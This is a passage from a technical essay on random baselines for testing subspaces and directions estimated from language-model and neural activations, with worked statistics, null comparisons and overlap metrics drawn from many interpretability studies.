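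Their explanation is that activations tend to occupy far fewer than d dimensions. Suppose all activations lie exactly in an m-dimensional subspace. Then their projections onto m random directions are almost surely enough to reconstruct them, because m independent measurements determine m unknowns. With m = 100 and d = 3,584, a random 100-dimensional subspace would capture only about 2.8% of the squared length but all of the information. Real activations lie only approximately in such a subspace, so some information is lost.

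A classifier can also be highly accurate when its concept scores don't measure the concepts they are named after. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained one bottleneck with the VLG-CBM method on synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes in 36 classes. A classifier trained on its scores reached 100% accuracy. A fixed rule that treated each score as a measure of its named concept reached 4%, barely more than the 2.8% from guessing. The rule failed mainly because the object detector that supplied the concept labels had learned from natural images and didn't recognise many of the simple shapes.

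### Fitted and unfitted subspaces

The random subspaces so far were drawn without looking at the data. An estimated subspace is fitted to the data, which gives it an advantage on that data even if there is no underlying structure to find.

In 300 examples of isotropic noise in 2,560 dimensions, the top four singular directions capture about 2.4% of the variance, while four random directions capture 0.16%. The fitted subspace therefore captures about 15 times as much variance as the random one in the examples used to fit it. On new examples of the same noise, both capture 0.16%.

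The Marchenko–Pastur edge gives an approximate formula for the fitted capture on pure noise, as long as k is much smaller than N:

k(1/√N + 1/√d)².

For k = 4 and d = 2,560, this gives:

| Examples N | Fitted, on the fitting data | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.4% | 0.16% |
| 3,000 | 0.58% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.26% | 0.16% |

The advantage shrinks with more data but remains at 30,000 examples. With only ten examples, the top four directions would capture over 40%.

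*Direction or Magnitude?* (Wen, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves that the top k singular directions capture more energy than a random subspace does on average, unless the energy is equal in every direction. It can't be equal when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because some directions then have no energy. Capturing more energy than an unfitted random subspace on the fitting data is therefore not evidence that the fitted subspace represents a concept or operation.

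One of Bell's measurements shows how large the effect can be. Bell used 200 samples to estimate the 128 highest-energy directions in the gradients of a model's loss with respect to its activations. In three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, these directions captured over 99% of the energy in those same samples, while random directions would have captured about 3%. But 200 samples span at most 200 dimensions, so the top 128 directions had to capture at least 64% whatever the data looked like. The gradients may well be concentrated, but when Bell split the samples in half, the subspace was not stable across the two halves.

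The advantage is even larger when the subspace is fitted to labels. Any 300 points in 2,560 dimensions can be separated perfectly into any two groups, except in special cases such as duplicate points. A probe fitted to randomly shuffled labels can therefore reach 100% accuracy on its training data, and so can the one-dimensional subspace spanned by its weight vector. A probe trained in a random 4-dimensional subspace would reach only about 55% on the same shuffled labels, and both probes would be at 50% on new data.

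Selecting a random subspace for its performance also fits it to the data. *Random-projection ensemble classification* (2015) does this to build a better classifier. It draws many random projections and keeps those with the lowest estimated error. In the example with means 20 apart, a random 4-dimensional subspace gives 64% accuracy on average, but the best of 50 would typically give about 76%. So the average random subspace is too easy a baseline for the best of 50 estimated subspaces.

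Testing on held-out data removes the advantage a fitted subspace gets from fitting noise. The subspace can still outperform a random one for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as aligning with the directions in which all activations vary most. Ruling out those reasons requires a different kind of random baseline.

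## Kinds of random baseline and what each one rules out

A random baseline, or null, keeps some properties of the estimated subspace and randomises the rest. If the estimated subspace does better, the properties they share can't be the whole explanation. An isotropic random subspace shares only its dimension with the estimated one, so beating it rules out very little. Other nulls keep more:

| Null | What it keeps | Explanation it can rule out |
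|---|---|---|
| Isotropic subspace | Dimension | Any subspace of this size would do |
| Covariance-matched subspace | Dimension and the overall pattern of variance | Any high-variance directions would do |
| Random directions within the top principal components | Dimension and the dominant subspace | Any directions in the dominant subspace would do |
| Shuffled labels, refitted | The activations and the whole estimation procedure | The procedure would find something for any labels |
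| Pairs with random signs | The pairs and the averaging | The pairs have no consistent difference |
| Directions from a learned dictionary | The size of the edit and the kind of direction | Any direction the model commonly uses would do |
| Energy-matched subspace | Dimension and the squared length removed | Removing this much of any activation would do the same damage |

### Three earlier controls

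Random controls for concept directions predate their use in language models. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained linear classifiers to separate an image network's activations for a concept, such as stripes, from its activations for random images. They used the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept vector. They measured, for example, the share of zebra images for which a small step along the stripes vector raised the network's score for "zebra".

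"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" (Kim et al., 2018), which introduced TCAV, notes that a random set of images also produces a concept vector. To screen out meaningless vectors, it retrains the classifier, typically 500 times, against a new batch of random images each time, and keeps a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. This shows that the result doesn't depend on the choice of counterexamples. But all 500 runs share the same concept images, so even a few randomly chosen images would pull every vector in a similar direction, and with 500 runs a small deviation from 0.5 becomes significant. A stricter null would also replace the concept images with random ones.

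*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) randomised the labels instead. In a control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

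*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are too unlike real ones. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has only one label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. High selectivity also doesn't show that the activations encode the property, because a probe that reads some correlated property would be just as selective. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) nevertheless takes high selectivity as showing that they do.

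Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced a control that removes random directions. To test whether BERT uses the grammatical information that probes can read from it, they repeatedly removed probe directions until a new linear probe was at most one percentage point more accurate than guessing. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, compared with 94% before any removal. For the control, they removed the same number of random directions.

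| Property | Directions removed (of 768) | Accuracy, random directions | Accuracy, probe directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |

For coarse part of speech, removing random directions lowers performance by 4 points and removing the probe directions lowers it by 32, so the number of directions removed explains little of the damage. For syntactic relations, the drops are 82 and 87 points. The paper concludes that BERT uses this information too, but the 5-point gap is weak evidence because both removals nearly destroy the model's performance.

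Removing random directions as a control can even do more damage than removing the probe directions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), this happened in two of three cases with the original removal method, but never with LEACE or a related method based on class means. One likely reason is that these two methods remove far fewer directions, and removing the same number of random directions does little damage.

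### Subspaces drawn without labels

The columns of a d × k matrix of independent standard normal numbers span a random isotropic k-dimensional subspace, and the matrix's QR decomposition gives k perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace. The normal distribution favours no orientation because its density depends only on a vector's length. If the entries were uniform between 0 and 1, every vector would lean towards the all-ones direction, and any two would have a cosine of about 0.75.

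For a covariance-matched subspace, multiply the normal matrix by the square root of the activations' covariance matrix before the QR step. This stretches the draws along each principal component in proportion to the standard deviation there. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the components, a single direction drawn this way captures about

(λ₁² + λ₂² + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)²

of the variance, which is 1 divided by the participation ratio. So for small k, and if no component dominates, the participation ratio takes the place of d in the k/d rule. With d = 4,096 and a participation ratio of 40, the chance level for one direction rises from 0.02% to 2.5%.

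A cruder option is to draw isotropic directions within the span of the top m principal components. This weights the m components equally and ignores the rest, so the result depends on m. It also requires m to be well above k, because if m = k, the k directions would fill the whole space and every draw would span that same space.

The choice between these nulls can reverse a conclusion about overlap. Suppose activations vary equally along 20 of 1,000 dimensions and not at all along the others. Two ten-dimensional concept subspaces lie within those 20 dimensions, and one captures 20% of the squared length of vectors in the other. An isotropic random subspace of all 1,000 dimensions would capture 1% on average, so the concepts look strongly related. But a random ten-dimensional subspace of the 20 active dimensions would capture 50% on average, so the concepts are unusually separate given where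 activations vary.

### Preparation and movement in motor cortex

The covariance-matched test comes from *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* (Elsayed, Lara and colleagues, 2016). The researchers recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another while the animals waited for a signal and then reached for one of eight targets. Most of the neurons were active during both preparation and movement. The researchers asked whether the two kinds of activity occupy the same directions in a space with one dimension per neuron.

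They compared 300 milliseconds of preparation with 300 milliseconds around the movement. They scaled down the most active neurons so that these wouldn't dominate, subtracted the average over the reach directions, and computed the top ten principal components for each period. Their alignment index is

(preparatory variance captured by the ten movement components) / (preparatory variance captured by the ten preparatory components).

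The denominator is the most that any ten directions can capture, so the index runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. The index was close to 0 in both monkeys.

Subspaces can be nearly perpendicular just because the space has many dimensions. One study of motor cortex tested whether this explained the low overlap between the subspaces for two periods of a task. It estimated the neurons' covariance from all times in the task, drew 10,000 samples of random ten-dimensional subspaces according to that covariance, and computed an overlap index for each sample. The random indices were higher than the real ones (p < 0.001), so the two periods' subspaces overlap less than random subspaces drawn from the directions the neurons use. Four existing models of motor cortex also had higher indices than the data.

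Isotropic draws would have been the wrong comparison because isotropic subspaces consist mostly of directions along which the neurons' joint activity hardly varies during either preparation or movement. Ten random directions in a 127-dimensional space capture 7.9% of the variance on average, so if the top ten components capture most of it, the isotropic index is only about 0.1. Against that baseline, a small index would look like an ordinary result of recording many neurons.

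The two kinds of activity can also be related even when the index is low. A linear map from the preparatory subspace to the movement subspace explained 95% of the variance in movement activity in one monkey and 97% in the other.

*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) used the index on neurons recorded in people playing a chase game. The index was 0.12 to 0.17 between activity for the player's own position and activity for other characters. Noise complicates such results, because two noisy estimates of the same subspace also fail to line up. On a related measure, the maps for the player and the chased prey had a similarity of 0.13, but the ceiling, estimated by splitting the data in half, was only 0.22. A random baseline doesn't correct for this noise, so it helps to report the ceiling too.

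### Shuffling the labels and refitting

The random subspaces described so far are drawn without the labels, so they lack the advantage that a subspace gets from being fitted. To build a refitted null, which has the same advantage, one shuffles the labels, repeats every step that used them, including any choice of k or layer, and scores the resulting subspace on the same held-out data.

For the difference between two class means, refitting on shuffled labels is close to a covariance-matched draw. The difference is then an average of many activations with random signs, so it is roughly normal, with a covariance proportional to that of the activations. LDA divides by the variance, so with shuffled labels it tends to give low-variance directions, which covariance-matched draws mostly miss. Refitting works for both estimators without adjustment.

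Shuffling labels without restriction can break too many associations at once. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often from early positions, so a probe that detected only position would beat probes fitted to fully shuffled labels. The study shuffled labels only among activations at the same position and fitted the control probes the same way as the real ones. All 50 real probes still did better than the controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

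Shuffling can't separate a concept from something that always accompanies it, such as negation from the extra length of negated sentences. Ruling that out requires a control edit, such as lengthening sentences without negating them, with its own subspace estimated in the same way.

### Random signs and the SteerCheck audit

With paired data, one can build a random baseline by swapping the two activations in each pair with probability one half, which flips the sign of their difference. This baseline can test the mean shift, but not a subspace from an uncentred SVD of the differences. Flipping a difference's sign leaves its energy along every direction unchanged, so the SVD returns the same subspace.

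In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared random signs with two other nulls in an audit of one steering vector. The vector was the mean shift from sycophantic answers, which agree with the user's mistakes, to truthful ones. They added it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and measured how much it changed the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, averaged over 128 questions.

A common control uses random vectors of the same length, but vectors of equal length can disturb the model by very different amounts because later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues instead matched vectors by how much they changed next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. They measured this change with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They scaled each vector until the divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11,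 without looking at the vector's effect on sycophancy.

They drew 320 vectors from each null. The real vector's effect was 4.23, and the threshold for the adjusted p-value was 0.01.

| Null | 95th percentile of effects | Draws above the real effect | Adjusted p | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| Within the top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.338 |
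| Random signs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.577 |

The steering vector passed the first two comparisons and narrowly failed the third. It failed partly because the four random-sign vectors with larger effects were nearly copies of it, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. A quarter of all random-sign draws had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering vector.

The first two spreads follow from geometry. The standard deviation for an isotropic direction in 5,120 dimensions is 1/√5,120, or 0.014. For a random direction in an eight-dimensional subspace, it would be 1/√8, or 0.354, if the real vector lay entirely in that subspace. The measured value is 0.338, which implies that about 91% of the real vector's squared length lies in the subspace.

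Random signs might seem to cancel the shared shift, but they cancel everything else equally well. Let u be the direction of the mean shift and Δᵢ the difference for pair i. Over n pairs, the random-sign average has a component along u of typical size rms(Δᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. Its total length is about rms(‖Δᵢ‖)/√n. The factor √n drops out of the ratio, which gives

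standard deviation of cosine ≈ A = rms(Δᵢ·u) / rms(‖Δᵢ‖).

The square of A is the share of the differences' total energy that lies along the mean shift. This share was 37% here, and collecting more pairs would not lower it. In the earlier example with differences (3, ±1, 0) and (3, ±2, 0), the share is 78%, and ten of the 16 possible sign patterns give a vector whose cosine with the mean shift has an absolute value of at least 0.83. The standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92 across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, all from two related series of Qwen models.

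The more consistent the pairs are, the more closely the random-sign vectors resemble the real one or its reverse. Before scaling, they would still be easy to tell apart by length, because a consistent shift keeps its length when averaged, while a random-sign average shrinks as pairs are added. Scaling every vector to the same disturbance removes this difference. Comparing the unscaled lengths is a better test of whether a consistent shift exists at all.

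Making exactly half of the signs negative avoids the near-copies, because it cancels whatever all the differences share. Luo and colleagues did this within blocks of 16 in a later experiment. But the null can then no longer produce the real pattern, in which every sign is positive, so the p-value loses its exact guarantee.

Random signs are also a valid baseline only if, without the intended effect, either member of a pair was equally likely to be the positive one. In these pairs, the truthful answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". Beating the baseline would therefore have shown a consistent difference between the answers, but it might have come only from those two words.

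The audit's second requirement was meant to catch vectors that help on average but backfire on some questions. It used the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects, which was −1.50, and the vector failed against all three nulls. It therefore failed the audit overall, although the researchers had not established how easily the second test could detect a real effect. A vector for continuing English text in French met both requirements in Qwen3-14B and in a DeepSeek model, with half of the signs negative in the third null.

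The audit shows that the vector's direction matters. At equal disturbance, it changes the answers more than nearly perpendicular directions or random high-variance ones do, and its exact reverse has an effect of −3.90. But draws with a cosine of about 0.3 to the vector still had 73% of its effect on average, and those with a cosine of about 0.7 had 91%. The random-sign null contains near-copies of the vector, so failing that test doesn't show that the vector is ineffective or unrelated to sycophancy. Luo and colleagues ran the cosine analysis after seeing the results, and these effect sizes come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

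None of the three nulls can rule out that a vector simply makes the model contradict the user. Luo and colleagues tested for this by presenting each of 64 new facts twice, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, the vector raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, but in three of them it lowered that score when the user was right.

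*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) obtained more favourable results with similar nulls in 109 steering settings across four models and seven behaviours. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the nulls (vectors of equal length, random-sign vectors and vectors with equal KL divergence) all averaged close to zero. The random-sign average is weak evidence because near-copies of the real vector and of its reverse are equally common and their effects tend to cancel out, so the upper end of the distribution matters more than the mean.

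### Directions from a learned dictionary

Isotropic directions may be unlike anything the model computes. To get more realistic directions, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of learned directions. They wanted to stop three models from revealing private data learned during fine-tuning. For each model, layer and type of data, they selected the dictionary direction that most reduced the log-probability of the private text, then tested it on new examples. They compared it with isotropic directions and 20 other directions from the same dictionary, with the same length at every token.

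The table shows the change in log-probability for people's names. More negative numbers mean stronger suppression.

| Model and layer | Selected direction | Isotropic average | Dictionary average | Dictionary directions stronger than the selected one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | −0.007 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | −1.04 | 2 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | −6.60 | 14 of 20 |
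| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.80 | −7.52 | −9.10 | 20 of 20 |

At layer 8 of Llama, the selected direction is weaker than most other dictionary directions, although it is more than twice as strong as the isotropic average. Many studies would count that margin over the isotropic average as a success. The selected direction clearly stands out only at layer 16 of Llama. That case was also the only one of 36 to pass all of the study's criteria, although 17 looked successful on log-probability alone.

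This null depends on what the autoencoder has learned. Its dictionary may contain several directions related to names, which would make the selected direction look less special than it is.

### Matching the size of the edit

For removal experiments, matching the number of dimensions isn't enough. Removing the 47.9% that ten language directions captured in Qwen2.5-7B would require about 1,700 isotropic directions out of 3,584, and the model would probably stop working.

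An energy-matched baseline uses random subspaces with the same dimension k as the estimated subspace, drawn from high-variance directions so that they remove about as much energy from the activations being edited. For example, one can draw k directions within the top m principal components, adjust m until the draws remove the right amount on average, and keep only draws within, say, 10% of the target. If removing the estimated subspace still does more damage, the amount of energy removed can't explain the difference. Removing equal energy doesn't guarantee equal disturbance to the model, so one could also match KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The matching should never use the outcome under study, since that would remove the difference the experiment is meant to detect.

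If a method searches for the best weights on its components, the random baseline needs the same search. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, started from a task vector, the mean shift caused by adding instructions or worked examples to a prompt. They split it into two interpretable components and a remainder, then searched for the weights on the two components that gave the highest accuracy. They also split the vector along two random directions and ran the same search, again with 42 trials. In one version, they excluded the plane of the interpretable components from the random draws. Searching with random directions also improved accuracy, but when the task vector came from instructions, the improvement was clearly smaller than with the interpretable components.

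Giving both searches the same budget was the right choice, but the components differ in size. In a model with d = 2,048, a random direction typically captures about 2% of a vector's length, so changing the weights on the random components could hardly change the task vector. The interpretable components may have been much larger. Because every search included the original vector and kept the best result, none could score below the original on the tuning problems. Some of the gain from random directions may therefore be selection bias.

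### How many draws are enough

With B random draws, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of draws that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the real result as one of the possible outcomes. If the estimated subspace were another draw from the null, it would be equally likely to have any of the B + 1 ranks, so it would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is the smallest possible p-value, however large the effect.

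| Draws | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |
| 320 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 |

Five draws can give a rough idea of the chance level but can't establish significance at 0.05. Correcting for multiple tests increases the number of draws needed. Luo and colleagues first used 100 draws per null, but their correction multiplied the smallest of three p-values by three, so no result could go below 3/101, or about 0.03. With that correction, reaching 0.01 takes at least 299 draws. Raj used 20 draws per null and rightly treats the comparison as descriptive, since the 97.5th percentile of 20 draws is close to their maximum.

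Some studies instead report how many standard deviations the real result is from the random average. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) does this with eight random directions at each steering strength. This gives finer resolution, but only by assuming the shape of the distribution, usually normal. Even with that assumption, eight draws give the standard deviation only to within about 27%. As a result, the range that a single new draw would fall outside 5% of the time is 2.5 estimated standard deviations either side of the average, rather than the usual 2.

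The estimated subspace should be compared with the spread of individual random subspaces, not with the standard error of their average. Suppose 100 random subspaces have an average accuracy of 65% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the estimated subspace reaches 68%. That is 7.5 standard errors above the average, but about 23 of the 100 random subspaces would do better.

### Training seeds and the choice of layer

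Drawing more random subspaces shows more precisely how unusual the estimated subspace is for a particular model and dataset, but not whether the result would recur with different examples, a retrained probe or a newly trained model. In the experiment by Horiba and colleagues, for instance, the five seeds changed only the random directions.

If probe training involves randomness, each subspace should get the same set of training seeds, and its scores should be averaged across seeds before the comparison. A hundred random subspaces with five seeds each still give a sample size of 100. For a claim about models in general, the sample size is the number of separately trained models. If there are five such models and the estimated subspace beats the median random subspace in all of them, the chance of that under the null is 1/32, or about 3%, however many random subspaces are drawn per model.

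Searching over layers also requires a correction. Multiplying the p-value by 32 for a 32-layer model is valid, but reaching 0.05 then takes at least 639 random draws. Comparing the estimated subspace's best score across layers with each random draw's own best score across layers can reach 0.05 with 19 draws.

This works well only if the scores are comparable across layers. Chance accuracy can differ a lot between layers, and without a correction, most of the best scores would come from the layer where it is highest. To correct for this, one can subtract the mean score of a layer's random draws from each of that layer's scores, then divide by the standard deviation of the draws' scores. When shuffling labels, one should use the same shuffle at every layer, so that neighbouring layers have similar scores, as they do with the real labels.

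Another option is to fix the layer beforehand. Raj chose layers on validation data and ran the nulls on separate test data, and Horiba and colleagues compared their searches at the layer where the original task vector worked best. The test then needs no correction for the layer search, but its conclusion applies only to the chosen layer.

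## Measuring overlap between subspaces of different sizes

Researchers often compare two estimated subspaces, for example to find out whether a model represents gender and profession along separate directions. The measured overlap depends on the metric and on each subspace's dimension, and a difference in dimension can easily affect it more than any real relationship between the concepts does.

### Principal angles

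Two subspaces with dimensions k₁ and k₂ have min(k₁, k₂) principal angles between them. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between two vectors that are each perpendicular to the vectors already chosen from their own subspace. If the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles, so a single SVD gives all of them.

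Take the plane spanned by the first two axes of a four-dimensional space, and a plane spanned by the first axis and the diagonal between the second and third. They share the first axis, so one angle is 0°. The other is 45°, the angle between the second axis and the diagonal. The usual way to summarise the angles is to add up the squared cosines:

S = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + …

Here S = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. S also equals the sum of the squared entries of AᵀB, which is the total capture of A's basis vectors in B. S ranges from 0, when the subspaces are perpendicular, to the smaller of k₁ and k₂, when one contains the other.

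The mean angle is a less informative summary. Two three-dimensional subspaces that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have angles of 0°, 90° and 90°, with a mean of 60°. Two subspaces with three angles of 60° have the same mean but share no direction.

### Which dimension to divide by

To get a score between 0 and 1, researchers divide S by a dimension. Suppose a one-dimensional gender subspace lies wholly inside a 28-dimensional profession subspace. The only principal angle is 0°, so S = 1, but the score could be almost anything:

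| Divide S by | Score | A score of 100% means |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller dimension (1) | 100% | One subspace contains the other |
| Larger dimension (28) | 3.6% | The subspaces are identical |
| Average dimension (14.5) | 6.9% | The subspaces are identical |
| Geometric mean (5.3) | 18.9% | The subspaces are identical |

The first two scores differ because the gender direction lies entirely in the profession subspace but takes up only one of its 28 dimensions. Removing the profession subspace therefore removes the whole gender direction, while removing the gender direction leaves 27 profession dimensions. The average and the geometric mean do not show this asymmetry. A similar asymmetry appeared in BERT, where erasing profession damaged gender information far more than erasing gender damaged profession information.

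*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) divides by the smaller subspace's dimension and correctly describes a score of 1 as meaning that the larger subspace contains the smaller one. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) also averages over the smaller dimension, but describes a score of 1 as meaning that the subspaces are identical, which is true only if their dimensions are equal. *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions* (Ye and Lim, 2014) extends a standard distance based on principal angles to subspaces of unequal dimensions. This distance is zero whenever one subspace contains the other, so it doesn't distinguish containment from equality either.

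### The chance level

The expected overlap of random subspaces follows from the k/d rule. On average, a random k₂-dimensional subspace captures k₂/d of each of the other subspace's k₁ basis vectors, so the expected total is

E[S] = k₁k₂ / d.

Only one of the two subspaces has to be random for this to hold. Dividing by the smaller dimension leaves a chance level of (larger dimension)/d, and dividing by the larger leaves (smaller dimension)/d. With d = 4,096:

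| k₁ | k₂ | Expected S | Divided by smaller | Divided by larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 0.007 | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.024 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 500 | 1.2 | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 500 | 61 | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 977 | 48.8% | 48.8% |

Larger subspaces therefore overlap more by chance. If concept A's subspace overlaps a 500-dimensional subspace by 12% and a 10-dimensional one by 5%, the 5% overlap is more surprising.

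The chance level has to use the same denominator as the score. In BERT, with d = 768, complete containment of the gender direction scores 1/28, or 3.6%, when divided by the larger dimension. The chance level when divided by the smaller dimension is 28/768, also 3.6%, so comparing the two would make complete containment look like chance.

The chance level also depends on whether the cosines are squared. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages unsquared cosines and compares them with 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. In 4,096 dimensions, such pairs have a mean squared cosine of 0.4% but a mean cosine of about 5%. Weighting directions by their strength changes the chance level too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares the matrices of attention heads, which have 128 dimensions each in a 768-dimensional stream, and derives a chance similarity of about 14.3%,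 whereas the k/d rule for equally weighted directions would give 16.7%.

### How easily real subspaces beat chance

For small subspaces, the standard deviation of S across random draws is about √(2/(k₁k₂)) times its mean, or 14% of the mean for two ten-dimensional subspaces. In 4,096 dimensions, a score of 0.5% for two such subspaces would be about seven standard deviations above the chance level of 0.24%, yet the subspaces would still be almost perpendicular. Statistical significance is therefore a poor measure of how much two subspaces have in common.

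*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares "persona" subspaces from four domains, including code and sports. For each domain, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on identical responses, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The top four singular directions of the activation differences formed the subspace. Subspaces from different domains overlapped by 51.3% on average, which is 657 times the chance level of 4/5,120, or 0.078%.

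That multiple depends heavily on the dimension of the subspaces. Identical four-dimensional subspaces would reach 1,280 times chance, while identical 100-dimensional ones could reach only 51 times. Nadaf also found that subspaces for writing style overlapped across domains even more, by 80.1%, or about 1,000 times chance. Applying almost the same contrast in several domains evidently produces a large multiple of chance.

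Nadaf therefore tested whether persona is just style by combining the domains into one eight-dimensional "core" for persona and another for style. The persona core overlapped the style core by 18.2%, against a chance level of 0.16%, and Nadaf concludes that about 82% of the persona core lies outside style. This is geometrically correct, but it counts all eight directions equally. An overlap of 18.2% means S = 1.5, and if the shared directions are among the strongest, style could account for much more than 18% of the persona differences. Nadaf also notes that persona overlaps itself 2.8 times as much as it overlaps style, but this compares four-dimensional subspaces with eight-dimensional ones.

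Subspaces can overlap more than expected by chance even when one comes from meaningless text. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), subspaces estimated from a model's output scores for ordinary continuations overlapped with those for nonsense continuations significantly more than random subspaces of the same dimension did.

### Why perpendicular is the default

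In d = 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.016, so most pairs are within one degree of perpendicular. Nearly orthogonal concept directions are therefore not evidence that the model represents the two concepts separately.

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained one probe to predict the correct answer to a question and another to predict the answer the model would choose, then compared the subspaces spanned by the probes' weight vectors. The mean principal angle between the subspaces was 60–80° in the middle layers and approached 90° in later ones. The baseline for random subspaces of the same dimension was about 88.7°.

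The middle layers therefore show real overlap, but this measure detects none in the later layers. The paper interprets this as the model routing knowledge and prediction along distinct directions. But two noisy estimates of the same subspace can also be nearly perpendicular, especially when they consist of probe weights, which depend on the noise as well as on the concept. The paper also finds that benchmarks with larger angles have larger gaps between what the probe can decode and what the model answers, with a rank correlation of 0.976 across eight benchmarks in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.619 in Qwen2.5-7B. This is evidence against pure noise, but some of the correlation is probably automatic, because the two probes' training labels coincide more when the model is right more often, and probes trained on nearly the same labels will have similar weights.

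Perpendicular subspaces can also carry the same information. For example, if every activation has the form (y, y), its two coordinates lie along perpendicular axes but are always equal. Park, Pyun and Jo tested for this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly the projections onto two subspaces arrange the examples, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the late layers, CKA was 0.4 to 0.8, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces. The projections therefore still had a lot in common at layers where the angles between the subspaces had reached chance level.

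### The dispute over concept geometry

The best-known argument about this problem concerns a 2024 paper by Park, Choe and colleagues, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They whitened the unembedding vectors, which a model uses to score each possible next token, and represented each concept, such as "animal", by a vector estimated from its words.

Their main theorem starts from the idea that making a model more likely to mention an animal shouldn't change the relative odds of a mammal and a bird. If vectors with this property exist, the vector for "animal" must be perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and to the difference between "bird" and "mammal". They also represent a category as a polytope, a shape with one corner for each member, such as a tetrahedron for mammal, bird, reptile and fish. They tested the theory in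 Gemma-2B (d = 2,048) and Llama-3-8B, using over 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The cosines the theorem predicts to be zero were close to zero.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the original code on concepts that should not show this structure: emotion words, five nonsense categories of unrelated objects, and animal categories with random, untrained unembedding vectors. The plots looked much the same in every case. They argue that the polytopes are trivial because a few points in a high-dimensional space almost always form one, and that whitening makes almost all vectors nearly perpendicular.

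They illustrate this with an invented hierarchy. Suppose a model has six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions, so that whitening makes the token vectors exactly perpendicular. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a a "lant". If a concept's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, each of length 1, we get

blegg · lant = 1/3 and blegg · blegg = 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3.

So blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0, as the theorem predicts, even though the categories are meaningless. The relation fails for the sum, which the post uses instead of the average. The same calculation works for any category and any subset of it, because the subset's tokens also contribute to the larger category's average. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular, but Golechha and colleagues expect the relation to hold approximately.

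Park replied that the plot for emotions never estimated a vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, the cosine between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy was 0.68, far from perpendicular. But Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and a revised version of the paper added three controls:

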